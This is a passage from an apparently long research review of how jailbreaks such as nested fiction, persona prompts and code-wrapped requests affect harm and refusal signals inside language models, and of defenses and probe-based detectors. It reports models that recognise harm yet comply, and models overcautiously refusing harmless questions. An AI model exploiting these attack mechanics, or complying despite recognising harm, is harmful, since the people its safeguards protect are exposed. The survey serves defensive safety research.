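He and colleagues recalculated the probe's output and the heads' scores after every token of the model's answer. In the DeepInception example from Llama 2 7B, both stayed close to the pattern for a harmless prompt throughout, and no refusal signal appeared as the dangerous content accumulated. The model may still have registered the harm in its own text, since a probe that mostly tracks refusal could miss it.

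In the AutoDAN example, the answer began with a refusal, and both measurements showed a strong refusal signal. The signal then faded, and the model went on to help. He et al. found this "refusal first" pattern in several prompts. Claude 3.5 Haiku did the reverse with the acrostic, starting to answer before it refused. An early refusal therefore doesn't guarantee that the rest of the answer is safe, and a count of harmful answers based on opening words would miss these cases.

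The larger the shift in the heads' activity, the more the probe tended to classify a jailbreak prompt as safe, with correlations from 0.64 to 0.79 depending on the model. Some of this agreement follows from the method, because the researchers used the probe's direction to choose the words they used to score the heads. The probe placed refusal-first prompts closer to refusal than the heads' activity would predict.

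He and colleagues describe no example in which a harm signal first appears during a direct answer. This does not contradict *HARC*, whose harm direction comes from the text of answers rather than the last token of a prompt. Applying both measures to the same DeepInception answers would show whether nested fiction hides the harm throughout or only keeps refusal low.

### What competes with continuing an answer

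A model that registers harm partway through an answer may still fail to stop. Deng and colleagues attributed this to competition between attention heads that support safety and heads that support continuing the text. They also asked what the safety heads contribute, since these could help the model recognise harm or act on that recognition.

Deng and colleagues used a version of the reply-inversion test, in which the model answers "Yes" if a request is illegal or harmful and "No" otherwise. They varied the strength of the safety heads and counted the "Yes" answers.

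| Strength of the safety heads | Llama 2 7B, harmful requests | Llama 2 7B, harmless requests | Qwen2.5 7B, harmful requests | Qwen2.5 7B, harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | 51.5% | 0.2% | 97.1% | 0.0% |
| Normal | 89.0% | 0.2% | 97.1% | 0.0% |
| Five times normal | 96.2% | 2.0% | 44.6% | 0.0% |

In Llama 2, strengthening the heads made the model identify more harmful requests and hardly affected harmless ones. Deng and colleagues conclude that these heads mainly recognise harm. In Qwen2.5, removing the heads made no difference to recognition, and strengthening them produced more "No" answers to harmful requests. The researchers attribute the increase to a stronger tendency to refuse, but a "No" is as ambiguous here as in the test by Zhao and colleagues.

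Once an answer has begun, pressure to continue might overcome different heads in the two models. In Llama 2, these might be heads that help identify danger, whereas in Qwen2.5 they might be heads that carry out a refusal after other parts of the model have identified the danger. But the test used plain requests with no answer under way, so it shows what the heads can do but not when they become active in an answer that has already begun.

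### Training models to stop later

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) argues that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of an answer. This is one explanation for why a model that has started to comply often continues. If the refusals in its training begin with the first word, the model gets little practice in refusing partway through an answer. *HARC* cites attacks that supply the first words of an answer as strong support for this view.

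*HARC* tries to correct the problem by training on the harm and refusal signals directly. For a harmful request, the training penalises the model whenever either signal falls below a margin $m$:

$$L = \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{refuse}})$$

Here $p_{\text{harm}}$ and $p_{\text{refuse}}$ are cosines with the two directions, and the margin is 0.5. A persona prompt with a harm score of 0.6 and a refusal score of 0.1 gets a penalty of 0 + 0.4 = 0.4, all of it because the refusal score is below the margin. A rewritten request with scores of −0.1 and 0.3 gets 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8, mostly because of its low harm score. The researchers apply this penalty twice, once before the answer and once to the average state over the answer's first 32 tokens. Further terms train the model to write refusals and to keep its harmless answers close to the original ones.

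A judge model rated each response from 1, a clear refusal, to 5, full compliance, and the researchers rescaled the average to run from 0 to 1. Across four attacks, the score fell from 0.430 to 0.092 in Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.632 to 0.133 in Qwen2.5 7B. For DeepInception, it fell from 0.245 in Llama and 0.637 in Qwen to 0.010 in both. Training only on written refusals reduced the DeepInception score to 0.090 in each model, so much of the protection against this kind of fiction did not require work on internal signals.

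However, training on written refusals alone made the models overcautious. Llama's refusal rate on the harmless questions in XSTest rose from 10.9% to 23.9%. The full *HARC* training lowered it to 3.5%.

The researchers added the parts of the method one at a time to test whether training on the answer tokens helps. Scores are averaged across PAIR, persuasive rewriting and CodeAttack, and lower is better.

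| Training | Llama, average | Llama, CodeAttack | Qwen, average | Qwen, CodeAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.492 | 0.350 | 0.631 | 0.417 |
| Written refusals | 0.180 | 0.455 | 0.312 | 0.505 |
| Refusals, with harmless answers preserved | 0.233 | 0.390 | 0.400 | 0.490 |
| Also signals before the answer | 0.120 | 0.270 | 0.147 | 0.270 |
| Also signals during the answer | 0.113 | 0.220 | 0.217 | 0.330 |
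| Both sets of signals | 0.120 | 0.290 | 0.173 | 0.340 |

The paper argues that defending against attacks which hide the harm until the model answers requires training on the answer tokens. If so, that training should help most against CodeAttack. It did in Llama, which scored 0.220 after training on the answer tokens and 0.270 after training on the signals before the answer (lower is better). In Qwen, training on the earlier signals worked better. In both models, combining the two did worse against CodeAttack than using either alone. With 100 prompts per attack, some of these differences may be noise. The stronger argument for the combination is that it caused the fewest refusals of harmless questions.

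The results also don't show that the trained models stop partway through an answer, because the scores rate whole responses and don't record where a refusal begins. After training, the models' internal states before answering DAN and PAIR prompts moved closer to their states on plain harmful requests. The method may therefore work largely by making models recognise the harm and refuse earlier. The states on CodeAttack prompts stayed close to those on harmless prompts, both before and during the answer, and these attacks remained the hardest for the method to counter.

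Circuit Breakers, an earlier method that *HARC* includes for comparison, trains a model to push its internal states away from their usual course on harmful content. In *HARC*'s own retraining, it reduced the average across the four attacks from 0.430 to 0.120 in Llama, but only from 0.632 to 0.509 in Qwen. On DeepInception, the nested-fiction attack, Qwen scored 0.647, no better than without training. Changing internal states can therefore protect one model against nested fiction without protecting another.

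The gains from *HARC* extended to Llama 3.1 70B, where the scores for PAIR, persuasion and DeepInception fell below 0.01 and the score for CodeAttack fell from 0.688 to 0.242. The researchers found that further fine-tuning could undo the training, and they didn't test attacks designed with knowledge of it.

### Recognition in written reasoning

A reasoning model that doesn't register the harm while reading a request could still recognise it while writing out its reasoning, before it gives the user anything dangerous. Written reasoning could therefore remedy late recognition, provided that the model acts on what it writes.

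A model that recognises harm does not always refuse. Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Outthink Their Safety*, describe reasoning models that override their own safeguards. In one type of failure, the model recognises that a request is highly risky and does not excuse the user's motives, yet provides the harmful content with a warning. The paper distinguishes this from a "risk blind spot", in which the model treats an obviously risky request as normal. Earlier recognition could help with a blind spot, but not with the first type of failure, because the model has already identified the risk.

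Fiction gives a model other ways to end up complying. *HarmThoughts* has a category for reasoning in which the model adopts a persona, such as a harmful character or an expert exempt from the usual limits. It has another for reasoning in which the model interprets the user's intent charitably and treats that as permission. A model can do either and still understand what the user is asking for.

*How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) draws a finer distinction, between reasoning that considers giving the harmful content and reasoning that rejects it but considers keeping the harmless parts of the framing. For instance, a model might decide to write a detective scene without any real instructions for making a weapon. The paper's scheme still classes this as a form of wavering, and therefore a fault. But such a scene would be evidence that the model had recognised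 the dangerous request as separate from the story around it.

The same scheme marks cases where the reasoning ends in a decision to refuse but the answer contains unsafe content, and cases where the reasoning ends with the request judged acceptable but the answer is a refusal. The written reasoning therefore does not always match the answer, and reading it is not enough to explain the model's decision.

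Researchers must also decide what counts as recognition. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), which studies models rewarded for misbehaviour during training, uses a judge model to label the reasoning before harmful answers. Separate labels record whether the reasoning calls the request harmful, whether it treats the request as hypothetical or fictional, and whether it includes a decision about whether to answer. A passing remark about danger does not count as such a decision. Researchers can therefore distinguish a model that weighed the harm and chose to comply from one that mentioned the harm but never considered refusing.

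According to Failure-First's *When AI Systems Know It’s Wrong and Do It Anyway*, more than a third of the compliant responses in a set of adversarial tests followed reasoning that had identified the danger. The analysis covered 2,554 passages of reasoning from 24 models. The figure is self-published, and because the prompts were meant to make models fail, it does not estimate how often this happens in ordinary use. It also depends on how the project judged whether a passage showed recognition of the danger.

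A model that mentions a risk in its written reasoning does not necessarily have an internal harm signal, because written reasoning may not match internal states. Training might have rewarded cautious-sounding reasoning. Researchers could test this by measuring the model's activations along the harm and refusal directions, first at the sentence that mentions the danger and again at the first token of the answer. If the harm signal stayed strong while the refusal signal faded, the model would have registered the harm but lost the connection to refusal. If both signals were weak at both points, the statement would look more like a learned phrase.

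Longer reasoning gives a model more chances both to notice harm and to find a reason to continue. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* found that training on short or template-based reasoning made models about as safe as training on long, complex reasoning. Chowdhury and colleagues found that Qwen3 still complied with most role-play requests when it reasoned first. Neither study tracked a harm signal through the reasoning, so they don't show whether longer reasoning makes a model recognise harm earlier. They do suggest that a model can become safer without longer reasoning, and that reasoning before answering is not enough to make it refuse.

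## Does an active harm feature show that the model judges the request harmful?

An active harm feature does not by itself show that a model judges a request harmful. The feature may mark a dangerous topic, a request for harmful help, or a tendency to refuse. A plain request for something dangerous involves all three, so researchers need other prompts to tell which one the feature marks. Fiction is useful for this because a prompt may be full of crime without asking for anything dangerous.

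### One crime, five prompts

Suppose a researcher finds a feature that is active when a user asks for burglary instructions. The table shows how the feature should behave under each reading on five prompts, assuming the model refuses only the plain request.

| Prompt | Marks the topic | Marks a harmful request | Marks a tendency to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request for burglary instructions | Active | Active | Active |
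| Scene in a novel where a family finds its house burgled | Active | Inactive | Inactive |
| Question about how to prevent burglaries | Active | Inactive | Inactive |
| Scene where a burglar teaches an apprentice a method that really works | Active | Active | Inactive |
| Scene where a baker teaches an apprentice a recipe | Inactive | Inactive | Inactive |

The family's scene and the burglar's lesson are both fiction about burglary, but only the lesson requires usable instructions. If the feature is equally active on both, it isn't specific to harmful requests. If it is active only on the lesson, it is responding to something other than burglary or fiction. It could still be responding to any scene in which someone explains a method, and the baker's scene tests that possibility.

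A topic feature might be inactive on the family's scene because storytelling features inhibit it. The question about prevention contains no story, so a topic feature should be active there.

Comparing the lesson with the plain request tests the third reading, that the feature marks a tendency to refuse. If the feature is active on both, it can't simply mark that tendency, because the model answers the lesson. If it is inactive on the lesson, it may track refusal, or the story may have changed how the model classifies the request. Testing the feature on a harmless question that the model wrongly refuses would help distinguish these explanations, since a refusal feature should be active on it and a harm feature should not.

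The amount of activity also matters. Suppose the feature scores 10 on the plain request, 6 on the question about prevention, 8 on the burglar's lesson and 7 on the family's scene. Outside fiction, asking for instructions adds 10 − 6 = 4 points to what the topic produces, but inside fiction it adds only 8 − 7 = 1. Fiction therefore removes three quarters of the activity specific to the request, even though the lesson still scores 80% as high as the plain request, which looks like a strong harm signal. The matched harmless requests in the role-play study of Chowdhury and colleagues allow this subtraction, but most other studies have no equivalent.

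### A username and a question about a book

Researchers usually name a feature after the texts on which it is most active, so the name depends on which texts they search. Chen and Lindsey ran into this problem when they studied Claude 3.5 Haiku's response to the prompt that spelled out "bomb" letter by letter. They reported that no features specific to making bombs drove the refusal, but the examples published with the graph made a few of the features look specific to bomb-making.

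In an appendix to the April 2025 update, Anthropic's researchers explained that these examples came from an open-source dataset that was too narrow. They had used internal data to label the features. To demonstrate the problem, they wrote more varied prompts by hand and measured how active two of the features were on them. The percentages below are relative to the highest activity in the published examples, so they can exceed 100%.

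| Feature | Prompt | Activity |
|---|---|---|
| Bomb | A username that happens to contain the letters "bomb" | 114.9% |
| Bomb | A question about what the word means in slang | 113.5% |
| Bomb | A request for a meme about the bomb emoji | 111.6% |
| Bomb | A plain request about making a bomb | 89.3% |
| Harmful request | The same request, worded as a full question | 78.8% |
| Harmful request | A question about what is in *The Anarchist Cookbook* | 78.2% |
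| Harmful request | A phrase that names a category of harmful content | 70.3% |
| Harmful request | The plain request, worded as a fragment | 68.2% |

The bomb feature was more active on the username than on the request for a weapon. It seems to respond to the word, or even part of a word, regardless of what the user wants. Its activity in a story about a bomb would therefore show only that the story contained the word.

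The harmful-request feature is harder to interpret. Its activity differed by 10.6 points between two wordings of the same request, but by only 0.6 points between the request and the question about the book. *The Anarchist Cookbook* contains instructions for explosives, so the feature could represent suspicion that someone asking about the book wants those instructions. But it was also active on a phrase that only names a kind of harmful content, as a moderation policy might. Of the prompts the researchers wrote, the one that activated the feature most strongly, at 110.3%, combined a violent political group, the book and bomb-making. The feature's activity may therefore increase as alarming associations accumulate, and a crime novel could contain many of those without including a dangerous request.

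The researchers chose these short prompts to make a point, and none was a story. The prompts don't show how often the feature is active on harmless text. The appendix also doesn't invalidate the experiments in which suppressing harmful-request features stopped Claude 3.5 Haiku from refusing, because a group of features can help cause refusals even if its label is wrong.

### Latent Guard

Detectors test the inference on a larger scale. If an internal score tracks harm, a detector built on it should flag dangerous requests under any framing, and not harmless ones. Zhao and colleagues built one, Latent Guard, from their harmfulness score at the end of the request. They computed the harmful and harmless centres by averaging the model's internal states over 100 examples of each kind. Latent Guard flags a prompt if its average score across layers is positive.

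The table shows the share of prompts that Latent Guard flagged. A perfect detector would flag 100% in the first three columns and 0% in the last.

| Model | Successful templates, including personas | Successful persuasive rewrites | Harmful requests the model accepted | Harmless questions the model refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100% | 41.6% | 93.9% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 100% | 65.0% | 59.3% | 21.5% |
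| Qwen2 7B | 53.5% | 75.0% | 54.6% | 8.4% |

Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to classify unsafe prompts, flagged at most 17.8% of the persuasive rewrites. It also flagged 15.6% to 50% of the harmless questions. The internal score was often better than Llama Guard 3 on these tests.

The false-alarm test favored Latent Guard, however. Its harmless questions came from XSTest, the collection of innocent questions with alarming words, and Zhao and colleagues also took some of the detector's harmless training examples from XSTest. The detector could therefore have learned that this style of question is harmless.

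It did much worse on ToxicChat, a set of real conversations with chatbots. The version built on Llama 3 caught 31.7% of the unsafe prompts and wrongly flagged 16.5% of the safe ones. The Llama 2 version caught 72.7% of the unsafe prompts, largely because it flagged most prompts, including 64.7% of the safe ones. Zhao and colleagues attribute these results to differences between the training examples and ToxicChat.

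One of their remedies suggests what those differences were. The Llama 3 version caught 41.9% of hateful texts in a moderation dataset from OpenAI. When the researchers added a few harmful examples from the same dataset to the harmful centre, such as 50 from its sexual category, it caught 91.1%. Sexual content and hate have little in common as harms, but texts from one dataset share a style, and many of these were statements rather than instructions. The added examples may have made the detector respond to that style. The published results cover only the unsafe categories, so they don't show whether the detector also began to flag harmless texts from the same source.

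### A detector that reads attention heads

Yin and colleagues built a detector from the activity that persists when a jailbreak succeeds. They call it training-free because it needs no gradient training, although it does need labelled examples to choose its components and its cut-off. It measures how far each attention head's output points along the refusal direction just before the answer, then expresses that as a number of standard deviations above the head's average on harmless prompts. It keeps heads that separate harmful from harmless prompts well and averages the $m$ highest scores:

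$$Z = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{h\,\in\,\text{top } m} z_h$$

If five heads score 4, 3, 1, 0 and −2 and $m$ is 2, the detector averages the top two scores and gets 3.5. Heads whose scores an attack has lowered are left out of the average, which helps explain why the detector holds up well against jailbreaks. In Gemma 2 27B it averages only the top 38 of 952 candidates, but in Llama 3 8B it averages 875 of 1,055, so this protection is much weaker there.

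The researchers tested it on ten datasets, each with equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts. They report macro-F1, which combines missed detections and false alarms into one score with a maximum of 1. With Llama 3 8B, it scored 0.888 overall and 0.943 on WildJailbreak, a set of adversarial prompts. Using the model's own refusals as the detector scored 0.797 overall and 0.888 on WildJailbreak.

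But a single score may not show how often a detector flags harmless prompts. On OR-Bench-Hard-1K, a set of harmless prompts that safety systems tend to refuse, the detector wrongly flagged 58.2%, while the model itself wrongly refused 67.1%. A detector based on the refusal direction seems to inherit much of the model's tendency to refuse harmless requests.

Yin and colleagues also examined a role-play attack that asked for the full script of a copyrighted film in a magical-realm scenario. Detectors in three models flagged it. Words such as "script", "movie" and the film's title raised the score in all three, while words describing the magical realm had weak, negative or mixed effects. The researchers conclude that the detector can identify the true intent behind a scenario, but a harmless request for a review of the film's script would use the same words. The example shows that the detector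 responds to the subject inside the role-play. Showing that it responds to intent would require testing a harmless request in the same magical realm.

Neither detector has a published false-alarm rate for harmless fiction or role-play. The closest evidence is from XSTest and OR-Bench, which both contain harmless prompts that look dangerous, but neither result isolates the effect of putting a request in a story.

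### Harm or the look of a dataset?

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, argue that probes mostly learn surface patterns. They trained probes on the state at the last token of the prompt in Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models. Accuracy was at least 98% on new prompts from the training datasets but fell sharply on other datasets. A Llama 3.1 8B probe trained with harmful examples from one collection scored 99.5% on new prompts from its training datasets, but detected only 29.0% of the harmful requests in HarmBench and 41.7% of those in AdvBench.

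A classifier that counted words and short phrases, with no access to the model's states, did nearly as well on familiar data. Its accuracy ranged from 84% to 100% and was usually above 95%. The datasets evidently differed enough in wording that a probe could separate them without detecting harm.

Wang and colleagues tested what the probes had learned by having GPT-4o replace the dangerous parts of harmful requests with harmless ones while keeping the grammar and length. For example, a request to make a bomb became a request to make bread. They then had GPT-4o paraphrase the harmless versions. The table shows how often the probes wrongly flagged each kind of harmless text made from AdvBench as harmful.

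| Model | Harmless content, original structure | Harmless content, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 75.6% | 17.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.4% | 4.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 73.6% | 0.2% |

The content was harmless in both columns, so most of the false alarms came from how the requests were phrased. The probes wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of the safe questions in XSTest, which suggests that they also relied on alarming words.

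This is a problem for research on framings. A story may score high on a harm feature because it keeps the alarming words, even if it asks for nothing dangerous, or score low because it changes the phrasing, even if the model still represents the harm.

The experiment doesn't rule out that models have a general representation of harm. Surface cues were enough in the probes' training data, and different data might have forced the probes to use something else. The edited requests also read oddly, because GPT-4o was told to choose replacements that sounded like the original words. An unusual phrase might look suspicious for reasons unrelated to structure.

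Wang and colleagues believe that the models understand harm, because the models classified prompts almost perfectly when asked. Llama 3.1 8B correctly classified 99.5% of the HarmBench prompts and all of the harmless ones. But the harmless prompts were ordinary instructions, which the word-counting classifier could also distinguish from harmful ones. Asking the models to classify the bread versions would have tested understanding better.

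David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, report better generalisation. They used 13 datasets of jailbreaks, attacks and ordinary chats, and tested each probe on a dataset left out of its training. On HarmBench, their basic Llama 3.1 8B probe scored a randomly chosen harmful prompt above a randomly chosen harmless one 81% of the time (an AUC of 0.81), compared with 50% for guessing.

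This is compatible with the collapse that Wang and colleagues found. Suppose a probe flags prompts that score above 0.5, and it gives two unfamiliar harmful prompts 0.4 and 0.3 and two harmless ones 0.2 and 0.1. It misses both harmful prompts, but it scores them above the harmless ones, so its AUC is 100. New data can shift all the scores without changing their order. More varied training data probably helped as well.

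In earlier work by Fomin, which David and Fomin cite, the AUC was still 8 to 16 points lower on datasets left out of training than on familiar ones. Fomin identified dataset-specific features but did not find that they caused the drop, so surface cues may not fully explain it.

In their main experiment, David and Fomin added a short instruction after the user's message. When they asked the model to classify the message as malicious or benign, the probes' AUC rose by 3.8 points in Llama 3.1 8B, 3.2 in Gemma 4 12B and 0.6 in Qwen3.5 9B. When they asked it to choose between the meaningless labels "A" and "B", AUC rose by 3.6, 2.7 and 1.2 points respectively. The gain evidently came mostly from asking the model to classify at all. David and Fomin do not claim that their probes measure harmfulness.

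Their results also show how much a probe's score can depend on nearby text. In Llama, adding an instruction to read the message carefully, with the attack prompts unchanged, barely affected average AUC but cut AUC on one dataset from 83 to 63. A fictional framing adds far more text, so a change in a probe's score under that framing could have little to do with perceived harm.

### Readable is not the same as used

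Even a probe that detects harm reliably may rely on information that the model doesn't use to produce its answer. The model's earliest activations already carry information about the words of a request, and a probe can use that information whether or not the model does. Wang and colleagues found that a probe on the first layer of Llama 3.1 8B reached 97.9% accuracy on data similar to the probe's training data, although the model had done almost no processing by then.

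In David and Fomin's setup, the monitoring software adds a classification instruction to a temporary branch of the model's stored state, reads the probe and then discards the branch. The probe's signal arises only because of that instruction, and it can't influence the model's answer, which is the same as it would have been without the monitor.

A model may correctly call a scene dangerous when asked, but not represent the danger in the same way while writing it. In the reply-inversion test, Zhao and colleagues changed the model's stated judgement by editing its internal states, which is evidence that it can use the harmfulness direction. The result doesn't show that the model uses that direction when nobody has asked about harm.

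In another experiment, the researchers trained models on 50 to 400 examples of harmful requests paired with compliant answers. The models began to accept other harmful requests, but their harmfulness scores for those requests barely changed. If framing a request as a story has a similar effect, a high harm score during the request would be real but a poor predictor of what the model will do.

Editing the signal while the model processes a framed prompt would test whether the model uses it. To show that the signal concerns harm, the edit should have much less effect on harmless requests in the same story. The three attention heads in Llama that Chowdhury and colleagues identified came closest to meeting this condition.

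### What an attribution graph can leave out

Attribution graphs trace how active features influence an output, so they show more directly than probes whether the model uses a harm feature. They are better at showing how a refusal came about than why one didn't occur, so they are less informative when a framing such as fiction or role-play gets the model to comply.

Suppose researchers trace the first word of the burglar's lesson and find no harmful-request features in the graph. Those features may have been inactive. Because a graph includes only active features, it would not show what kept them inactive, such as weak input or inhibition from storytelling features. They may also have been active but pruned because they had too little influence. Or the auxiliary network may have failed to capture the relevant computation, leaving it hidden in an error node.

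The last possibility has occurred. When Anthropic's researchers traced the refusal of the spelled-out word, error nodes hid the cause. The model also refused the harmless question about detecting a bomb, so harmful-request features probably contributed to that refusal. If so, it would be wrong to treat their activity there as a correct judgement of harm.

The graphs hold attention fixed, so they also wouldn't show why a model failed to connect a dangerous subject in a story with the instruction about it, as happened with the acrostic.

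Lindsey and colleagues gained satisfying insight on about a quarter of their prompts, and those probably had simpler mechanisms than the rest. Long stories have more tokens and more active features than the short prompts in the published graphs, so researchers might be unable to explain a larger share of them. If they published only the stories whose graphs made sense, readers could get the impression that fiction affects the model through a single, simple mechanism.

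A more reliable method would be to first compare features across plain and framed prompts, including features that become inactive, and then use graphs to look for the cause of any difference.

### From small models to frontier systems

Most of the internal evidence comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku and open-weight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The few results from larger models suggest that some findings carry over but the details change.

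When Yin and colleagues repeated their analysis of attention heads on Llama 3 70B, the weakened heads were again in early layers and the strengthened ones in middle layers. Suppressing eight weakened heads had made the 8B model answer 95% of harmful requests, but it raised the 70B model's rate only from about 6% to 7%. Suppressing about 40 raised it to 97%. These are similar shares of the heads examined, 1.9% (8 of 416) in the 8B model and 2.3% (40 of 1,728) in the 70B model, so the number of heads involved may grow with model size. The 70B analysis used 40 successful attacks and 50 test requests, and the researchers call it preliminary.

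Using a larger model did not make the probes more reliable. Wang and colleagues found that a Llama 3.1 70B probe classified 13.0% of HarmBench requests as harmful after training on one collection of harmful questions and 0.5% after training on another. The figures for the 8B model were 29.0% and 7.5%. A larger model may represent harm more accurately, but a probe trained on narrow data can still fail to detect it.

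Newer models may also differ because developers have trained them on more jailbreaks. If that training has taught a model to treat some kinds of role-play as suspicious, its harm features might respond to the framing itself. A separate guard model may also screen requests to a deployed assistant, so a blocked answer need not reflect the assistant's own features.

No system card (the safety report a developer issues with a new model) or research paper on the frontier models of 2026 appears to report how harm features or directions behave on fictional or hypothetical requests. Outside researchers can't study this in closed models because they have no access to the internal states.
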